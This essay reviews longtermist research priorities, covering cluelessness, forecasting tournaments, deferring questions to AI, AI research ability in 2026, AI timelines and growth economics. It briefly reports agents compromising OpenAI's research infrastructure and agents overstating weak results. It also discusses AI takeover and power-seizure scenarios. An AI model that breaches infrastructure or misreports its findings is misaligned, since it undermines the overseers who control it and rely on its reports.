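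In this example, research could help a great deal. A demographer who showed that *q* is at least 0.4 would raise the lowest answer to 0.4, and the donor could give with confidence. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats the astronomical stakes as a reason to at least attempt research on the long term. But high stakes don't show that such research would succeed. The demographer can study what happened after child mortality fell in dozens of countries, but researchers have no comparable set of transitions to advanced AI to study.

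Other philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that Lenman is too pessimistic, because we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so we are more clueless than Greaves believes. Arguing from patterns works best for things people have done many times, such as saving lives, and worst for the unprecedented events that interest longtermists.

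Cluelessness also threatens the case for ordinary charity. If a donor buys bednets instead of trying to improve the far future, because she can't predict it, her donation still has unpredictable effects on the far future. If those effects count, she needs some reason to believe they don't outweigh the lives she saves.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Greaves's donor knows that population is the issue, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we usually don't know what the issues are. To calculate an expected value, we have to list the possible outcomes and give each a probability and a value, but we can't list most of the outcomes that matter over millions of years. For example, "humanity survives" covers countless futures that nobody has described.

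DiGiovanni argues against relying on intuition to choose between strategies when we can't complete the list, because we have no reason to think our intuitions account for unknown factors precisely enough. He therefore proposes a version of expected value that allows for unawareness, and argues that we can't use it to rank one strategy above another. If he is right, someone who wants to benefit everyone impartially, wherever and whenever they live, should suspend judgment about which strategy is better.

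The argument has some historical support. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks people worry about today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. An expert ranking ways to protect humanity in 1920 would probably have overlooked nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, and might have recommended faster progress in physics.

DiGiovanni disputes the natural reply that a careful guess must be at least slightly better than chance, and that a slight advantage is enough when the stakes are enormous. In DiGiovanni's view, "slightly better in expectation" doesn't make sense here, because even a claim to be right 51 per cent of the time assumes something about how the unknown factors affect the answer, and we don't know how they do.

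In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument and asked for critiques. The normative premise is that an impartial altruist needs more than a promising rule of thumb to prefer one action to another. She needs reason to think that an ideal calculation of all the consequences would favour it. The empirical premise is that we don't have such reasons. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of the critiques, attacks the empirical premise by questioning where the line falls between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems on which we should suspend judgment. For example, we trust our guesses about tomorrow's traffic although we haven't thought of everything that could delay us. DiGiovanni recognises a version of this difficulty but thinks that, wherever exactly the line falls, we should suspend judgment about how to promote the impartial good.

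The critique makes it harder to accept that we are *always* clueless. It does less to support claims about the next million years, which resemble the cases where DiGiovanni's argument is most convincing much more than they resemble traffic. If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, it also applies to research, because nobody can foresee everything that will follow from publishing a result. A scholar who accepts it could still choose a topic because it will help people alive today or because she has promised to study it, but she couldn't claim that her choice makes the world better once all its effects are counted.

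### How few decisions longtermism covers

Thorstad (2021) takes a more moderate position in *The scope of longtermism*. Longtermists first developed their view for philanthropists who were willing to support any cause, and some now suggest that it holds for most decisions. Thorstad suspects that fairly few decisions include an option whose expected long-run benefits far exceed anything achievable in the short run.

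He identifies three phenomena that reduce the number. The probability of a large long-run effect may shrink faster than the size of the effect grows. The chances of long-run benefit and long-run harm may roughly cancel out. People may also be unaware of the options that would do the most for the future, even if such options exist.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, Thorstad thinks the Spaceguard programme, which searched for large asteroids on course to hit the Earth, avoids all three problems. Preventing extinction clearly matters in the long run, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and people knew enough about the option to take it. Spaceguard is therefore a useful standard for other projects. Research on an AI treaty may concern something just as lasting, but no theory predicts states' behaviour as well as Newton's predicts an asteroid's path.

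Thorstad's conclusion leaves room for longtermist research. A doctoral student who is free to choose any subject is in a similar position to a philanthropist who will support any cause. A labour economist with a dataset on school attendance and two years of funding left has fewer options, and the best use of her time may have nothing to do with the far future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. That could widen longtermism's scope, since one constitution governs many decisions, but only if the effects of institutions last longer than Tarsney fears.

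### What forecasting records show

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

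The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the shorter-range forecasts. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The clearest miss was an AI achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. According to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, experts had given this an 8.6 per cent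 chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

Experts again underestimated AI progress in a later survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

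These results are good evidence that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, though the misses are not independent, because one fast trend can cause them all. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly now has a reason to reconsider the danger, but benchmarks can't show how dangerous capable AI would be.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the disagreement either. If AI has not killed everyone by then, the Bayes factor in favour of the superforecasters' estimate will be

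(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03,

which is almost no evidence at all. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be there to do the sum.

Records of longer forecasts are scarce. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political experts fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, although Tarsney points out that it stayed significantly above chance in Tetlock's data. Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts made more than a century ahead. A good record over three years can show that a forecaster is careful and well calibrated, meaning that events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, but it can't show that she knows what effects a treaty signed this year will have in 2500.

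To steer the future, a funder also needs to forecast what difference an action would make, whereas most tournament questions are about what will happen. If a government adopts a safety rule and no disaster follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

### Working around the objection

Longtermists often reply that they need only influence an event in the next few decades whose effects will last, and don't need to predict the year 3000. For extinction, this is a good answer to the worry that effects fade over time. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements for human civilisation would arise at a rate of no more than one in a million per year, so if humanity died out this century, the loss would probably last a very long time. The reply also means that longtermists only have to forecast a few decades ahead, a range over which people have at least some track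 record, though a poor one on AI.

The reply doesn't remove complex cluelessness. A study of how engineered viruses could evade vaccines helps both people who make vaccines and people who make weapons, and the two effects are not symmetrical. Asteroid surveys avoid most of this difficulty, but few questions about AI do. The reply also doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, because survival is worth having only if the futures that follow, including those nobody has imagined, are good on balance.

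Another strategy is to keep options open. For example, a state might postpone any permanent division of resources in space so that better-informed people can decide later. This does not require knowing which division is best, only believing that later people will choose better than we would, which the growth of knowledge since 1600 makes plausible. The options need to stay open only until people have learned more, so it matters less if the effects of postponing fade over time.

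Waiting also has predictable effects, however. A state that holds back may leave the resources to a rival with worse aims, and keeping an option open for wise successors also keeps it open for a dictator. Waiting seems best where a decision is hard to reverse and delay would do little harm. It also relies on the long-run judgement that our successors will do better, so it doesn't help anyone who already accepts DiGiovanni's argument.

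The remaining possibility is to study forecasting itself. Tournaments have already shown experts that they underestimated AI, so they can correct for it. Researchers could ask more questions about the near-term effects of particular policies, and test the answers by comparing places that adopt a policy with places that don't. AI systems may eventually forecast better than people, but how soon is in dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a February 2026 survey on this question gave a very different impression from the full report. Even a much better forecaster would have no outcomes from the distant future to learn from.

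Historians could extend the record backwards by collecting reforms from 1600 or 1700, finding out how long each one lasted, and comparing that with what people expected at the time. This would provide rough estimates of Tarsney's *r* for different kinds of institutions and show how often the decisive event was one that nobody had considered. The sample would have to include forgotten reforms, because counting only the famous ones would make lasting change look much easier than it is.

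## Which questions must be answered before advanced AI arrives

A historian who starts collecting old reforms this year might finish in 2031. If AI systems can read whole archives by 2032, they could assemble the same collection in a few weeks, so her five years of work would have produced it only a year sooner. She might do better to study something else and leave this question to later, more capable AI systems, which is called deferral. In its broadest form, the argument for deferral removes nearly every topic from a longtermist's research list.

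### The case for deferral

Moorhouse and MacAskill set out the argument, in order to reject it, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It concerns problems that will arise only after people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human:

1. Superintelligent AI will be either aligned or catastrophically misaligned.
2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and whatever people have worked out about other problems will make no difference.
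3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.
4. So alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is often good advice. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who screens compounds by hand helps patients in the years before that happens, but her work hardly changes which drugs exist in 2060. The same is true of any question whose answer will be just as useful later and much easier to find.

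All three premises are open to doubt. The first leaves out the possibility that an owner misuses an AI system that is aligned with them. The second assumes that all AI takeovers are equally bad. If some of the civilisations that misaligned systems might build would be better than others, research on what values the systems would have could still matter. The third is only that people *can* use aligned AI to solve their problems. They also have to ask it in time, get an honest answer and act on it. Most of the exceptions that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe are ways in which one of these steps could fail.

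### Questions that cannot wait

Some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI systems might damage public debate with persuasive falsehoods before any system can help governments deal with the damage. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and superintelligence that arrived later would not help if that group controlled it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because an AI system can take over with less ability when powerful people help it.

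People can sometimes postpone a problem instead of solving it, for example by agreeing not to send spacecraft to other stars for now. Researchers would then need to work out how to secure the delay, but could leave the plan for settling other star systems until later.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But people who know little about a problem may set a bad precedent, which would then last just as long as a good one. This favours research on provisional rules with a review date over research on permanent ones.

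Institutions and people also take time to change. AI may not make treaty negotiations much faster, and officials need to learn about a subject before they can judge advice on it. Because terms of office last for years, the people in charge during a critical period may already be in office when it begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum.

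Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to advanced AI. Two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having them all, since 20 per cent would already make them enormously rich. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one state has won, it would have no reason to sign. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible, so research on how to enforce them would also have to come early.

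Finally, early work can affect what help people get from AI and when they get it. Researchers can collect the data that a useful system will need. Governments can change the rules that kept many British and American civil servants from using the best models in 2025. Companies can decide whether an AI adviser should challenge a politician's opinions or flatter them, and whether it should be available to everyone or only to a few leaders.

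### Applying the exceptions to three questions

These exceptions suggest that a question needs work now if someone will make a decision that depends on it before AI can give an answer they have good reason to trust. It also needs work now if people must start acting on the answer before then, for example because a treaty takes years or an opportunity is about to close. The same is true if the answer would change what help AI gives and to whom. Other questions can wait, unless answering them would do enough good in the meantime.

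Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how confident an AI system must be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses to comply. They raise this question about model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. It clearly needs an answer before superintelligence exists, because an AI system could receive such an order long before then, and the rule that a company writes now may carry over into its later systems.

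Another question is how inspectors could verify a ban on weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, which would assemble devices from individual molecules. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect nanotechnology to come late in a period of very fast progress and see limited value in preparing for it now. Inspections can't be designed until someone can describe the weapons. Most researchers can leave this question alone, but Moorhouse and MacAskill would still like a few people to become experts, because nanotechnology could affect other problems.

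Philosophers have argued for decades about whether adding happy people makes the world better, and no decision in the next few years requires a complete theory of population ethics. But a government or company might make a permanent decision that assumes an answer, for instance by instructing AI systems to create as many happy digital beings as they can. Philosophers could leave the complete theory for later and work out now which decisions would depend on it and how to keep those decisions reversible.

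In each case the result depends on when AI will be able to answer the question well.

### How well AI does research in 2026

AI companies report the fastest progress on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers delegate work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work.

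eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

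Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns everything and checks that it gets the same results. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. The improvement was very fast, but it was on a task where the right answer already exists.

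In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a known answer. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

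The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small datasets, some artificial, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised their drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

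Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, both from OpenAI, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Given how quickly AI systems improved on the replication benchmark, their result is good evidence about AI systems in mid-2026 but much weaker evidence about those in 2028.

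Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to reviewers without telling them which ones were AI-written. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues think such results prove little, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

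### From engineering to philosophy and strategy

AI may do well at philosophy, since philosophers don't need a laboratory or have to wait for experiments. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to speed up research most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science.

A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a programmer finds out quickly if code doesn't run, but there is no comparable test for an argument about population ethics. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments failed mainly because they couldn't tell whether they had answered the question, or when to abandon an approach and start again. Philosophers and strategists rely on these judgements even more than engineers do. An agent doing philosophy could answer every objection by adding a caveat and produce a long, polished paper that gets nothing right, and readers might take years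 to notice.

In the same experiments, the AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later identified. AI may therefore become useful for criticizing strategic arguments well before it can write good ones. People who work on such questions could use it for that while still choosing the questions and judging the results themselves.

Even a correct answer helps only if people can recognise it. Forethought suggests that an AI system could earn trust through a record of good forecasts and checkable answers, and that this trust might extend to subjects where checking is harder. That extension is uncertain, since a system could forecast elections very well and still be wrong about ethics. If people learn that AI can argue persuasively for anything, they may also stop listening to its sound arguments, including one that reveals a crucial consideration. Leaving questions to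 AI therefore becomes workable later in philosophy than in drug discovery, where a clinical trial can settle whether the AI was right. People also can't leave research on how to check AI arguments entirely to the systems whose arguments need checking.

Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless expect AI to take over some macrostrategy. They think that before an intelligence explosion ends, AI systems could greatly improve on what people, including the two of them, have worked out about managing it. They offer no detailed plan for automating this work, but they recommend preparations that would make it happen sooner. Researchers could write well-defined questions for AI systems to answer, collect relevant data, and develop scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Developers could also start building AI forecasters, policy advisers and tools that check arguments.

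Getting good strategic advice three months sooner could matter a great deal. If technology were advancing at ten times its usual speed, it would be like getting the advice two and a half years sooner today. But it is hard to know when the advice is good. One possible test, adapted from the NeurIPS experiment, is to give an agent the question behind an unpublished strategy paper and ask the paper's authors to grade its answer. That would show whether the agent reasons as well as the authors by their own standards, but the authors might be wrong too.

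### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

People who forecast "advanced AI" often mean different things by it. Ord reports most of the forecasts below, and Ryan Greenblatt's comes from a 2026 post on Multiplier by the forum user tlevin.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
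| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | Full automation of AI research and development | About 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | Median 2032 |
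| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts, since AI could outperform most experts years before firms had handed it every remote job. But when Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast in 2023 when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of remote jobs, their medians were still far apart. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

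*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, finds that events have moved about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Its new dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Companies don't always go that fast. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks this summer on its latest models intended for deployment, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If governments or companies slow AI down further, the dates will be later than forecast, even if the technical assumptions are correct.

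Ord concludes that nobody should plan around a single year. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the AI he describes, but gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by the end of that year. Well-informed people disagree widely, and most are very uncertain themselves, so Ord recommends spreading one's probability over several decades. He warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because that probably won't happen until the events are happening. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

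A philosopher deciding whether to leave a question to AI needs to know when AI will answer it reliably and when somebody will have to act on the answer. None of the dates above exactly matches either of these. Full automation of AI research could come well before AI can answer the question reliably, and close to when somebody has to act. If the philosopher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the decision will come before AI's reliable answer, working on the question now keeps at least 30 per cent of the value it would have had if AI were never going to help.

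### Early work and late work

Long before these forecasts, Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that we are nearsighted about the future, so somebody who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may later learn that it was the wrong way, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

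Other kinds of work are more valuable when they come early. Correcting the direction of a field saves more effort the sooner it happens. Early education is useful for more years, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, so adding researchers at the end can't replace an early start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered. He recommended concentrating on direction, training and growth for about a decade, and leaving most work on specific risks until later.

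A commenter replied that people often find the right direction by doing concrete research, and that such research attracts people who want to do research rather than talk about it. Ord had allowed for some early research for those reasons.

In 2014 Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 26 years away. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away. The decade he set aside for preparation is also over. By his own reasoning, longtermists should now spend a larger share of their time on specific research than he recommended then.

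Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon don't rule out slow projects, though. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing and publishing delays. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they take AI into account. But his calculation leaves out the chance that AI will make the work redundant before it appears, which matters much more for a survey of evidence that AI could soon compile in an afternoon than for a book meant to inspire people.

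### Three possible arrival dates

How likely a date is does not settle how much attention it deserves, because people may be able to achieve more if AI arrives at some times than at others. In Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They use "leverage" for the good that somebody's work would do if a given scenario came true, and they consider two kinds of work:

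value of preventing an AI takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover,

value of improving the future = improvement achieved × chance of avoiding a takeover.

People often argue for concentrating on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, because fewer others will be working on the risk and the danger will be greater. MacAskill and Taylor reply that the second factor in each product also depends on the date.

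They estimate the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. These are the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of giving power to people with good enough values, and of those people then reflecting and cooperating well. Each of them made separate guesses, which they report in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the version on the organisation's website:

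| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but doesn't change their order. Most of the disagreement between Taylor and MacAskill comes from the third probability, the chance that people with good enough values will have power. For 2035, Taylor puts it at 65 per cent and MacAskill at 19.5 per cent.

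Both rate the 2035 scenario highest. They fear that very fast progress in 2027 would let a few people take control, and that by 2045 authoritarian states would have more influence. On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29 or 54 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. If the two scenarios are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points there. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she needs 2.6 or 3.1 points.

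MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet the first condition, because the field will be short of skilled people if AI arrives soon. Funders probably won't meet it, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars that quickly. Funders would have more good uses for their money around 2035, perhaps including paying for human-level AI labour. For work on the quality of the future, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour 2045, because they expect humanity to be more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later.

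They have little confidence in the numbers and say that, on another day, their guesses might have put 2027 first. A funder can't learn much from a difference of 30 or 50 per cent between products of four guesses. The formulas are more useful because they make people count what comes after the danger as well as the danger itself. Some work for a late arrival has to start now, so focusing on 2045 doesn't always mean waiting.

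### What a choice of year does to a choice of work

The post on Multiplier applies similar reasoning to one career decision. Someone is considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 that would make her 40 per cent more effective each year until 2036. The post argues that she should consider when the most important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when the technology will arrive. Greenblatt estimates that about 15 per cent of the importance of these decisions falls before 2029, 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 per cent later.

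The degree is worth taking on those figures, because she loses the 15 points before 2029 but gains 40 per cent of 45 points, which is 18. But tlevin supposes that each unit of work before 2029 does three times as much good as one between 2029 and 2036, because fewer people will be working on the problem and the situation will be easier to understand. The loss then rises to 45 points while the gain stays at 18, so she should start work at once.

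The factor of three is a crude adaptation of answers to a different question in a 2024 survey, and tlevin says it may be completely wrong. But any factor above 1.2 is enough to make the degree a mistake. The degree is the better choice for someone who doubts that early work has any special advantage. In this comparison, it also beats a long research project aimed at a late arrival of advanced AI, because the project's author has to guess what AI development will look like in ten years, while a graduate can adapt.

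People with the same forecast can therefore reasonably choose different questions. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Somebody who already advises a company on its model specification could study which orders an AI system should refuse next year. A student starting a doctorate now will finish around 2031, so she needs a question that will probably still be open then and that AI won't have answered convincingly.

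## Economics: growth, bottlenecks and who receives the gains

An economist who writes her doctorate on school attendance can expect good data and a supervisor who knows the methods. But the children she studies may not start work until the 2040s, and if AI can do nearly all office work by then, her estimate of how much an extra year of school raises their wages will be out of date. A colleague could instead study how fast the economy would grow if machines did the research, or who would own those machines. He is more likely to find nothing, but anything he does find may inform decisions that are hard to undo.

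### Two agendas for economists

The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) is for governments, philanthropists and individuals who want to do the most good with limited resources. The institute's economists looked for questions that could change these readers' decisions. They also looked for questions that few researchers had explored, because they expect research to have diminishing returns. About half of the agenda concerns how to set priorities. For example, a gift to a charity may lead other donors to give less, and the economists want to know how large this effect is for the most effective causes. The rest covers catastrophes, AI, population and inequality, and ways to make governments consider later generations.

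Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, start from the technology instead and identify nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, how income is divided, who holds the power to make decisions, economic relations between states, the flow of information, safety, people's well-being and the transition to the new economy. The safety challenge includes how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth. An early draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), shows that they chose subjects economists will have to rethink to prepare for transformative AI, whether or not others have neglected them.

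Labour markets rank very differently under the two rules. The Global Priorities Institute's economists note that others have already done important work on AI and jobs, so they focus on growth, regulation and political institutions. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors keep labour markets near the top, but much existing research measures how "exposed" each job is to AI, and their draft is instead about what jobs would remain if machines could do essentially all cognitive work, and whether social insurance that depends on having a job would still protect anyone. Many economists study AI and jobs, but probably far fewer study an economy that hardly needs workers, so how neglected the subject looks depends on how broadly it is defined.

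Other familiar topics become lower priorities on either list. Knowing how much a particular degree adds to earnings is less useful because some skills may quickly lose their value. Research on how unemployment benefit affects the search for work is less useful if there is little work to find. The priority of these topics should fall only in proportion to the chance that AI transforms the economy while people are still using the results. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent has little reason to abandon them.

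Neither list gives researchers a starting point. The draft contains sixteen large questions, and the Global Priorities Institute describes its own entries as broad themes that need more work before they can become papers. But many entries on the lists depend on whether AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it ever has. If it could, governments might have to redesign taxes and pensions within a few years, whereas otherwise they may have decades and could learn from their mistakes.

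### When AI supplies the researchers

One benchmark for explosive growth is 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial era. An economy growing at that rate would double every two years and eight months. Long-run growth comes mainly from new technology, so the potential speed of research matters a great deal.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In its usual form, the amount of technology that researchers add each year is

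L^λ × A^(1−β),

where *A* is the existing level of technology and *L* is research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. As long as people do the research, slow growth in the number of researchers limits technological growth.

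AI could remove the limit. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of technology doubles the number of AI researchers that people can run. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β, meaning that doubling research effort eventually more than doubles the level of technology.

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of technology takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. Technology in the equation becomes infinite in less than three and a half years, so something the equation leaves out must stop the process. If β is 1.5, the next three doublings take about 17, 24 and 34 months, and progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that a machine able to design better machines might not cause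 an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, although the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two effects that make an explosion more likely. Progress in one research field helps others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as a sign that the usual limits on growth could fail.

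### Tasks that resist automation

A new drug needs a promising molecule, a clinical trial and a regulator's approval. If AI finds the molecule in an afternoon, patients still have to take the drug for months before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose that a share *s* of the work on a project resists automation and keeps its old pace, while AI does the rest *m* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

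1 / (s + (1−s)/m).

If AI can't speed up a fifth of the work in a project but does the rest ten times as fast, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster again raises this only to 4.8, and no increase in AI speed alone could raise it above 5. Halving the share of work that AI can't speed up, with the original AI, raises the figure from 3.6 to 5.3.

The economist Ben Jones reaches a similar conclusion in a paper for a September 2025 Stanford conference on transformative AI. He argues that experiments, regulatory approval and the time people take to adopt inventions would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. He therefore thinks it matters more for AI to cover many tasks than to be superhuman at a few.

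Chips are a bottleneck in AI research too, because researchers need them to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs. A million AI researchers might have to wait to use the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but their findings were inconclusive.

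The share of work that is hard to automate may also shrink. Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. Forecasting growth therefore requires knowing how quickly AI and robots are taking over new kinds of task, which is harder to find out than how many they can do today.

### A century of progress in a decade

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine both effects in their Forethought essay on the intelligence explosion. They conclude that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down. That period begins when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, which they expect within about twenty years.

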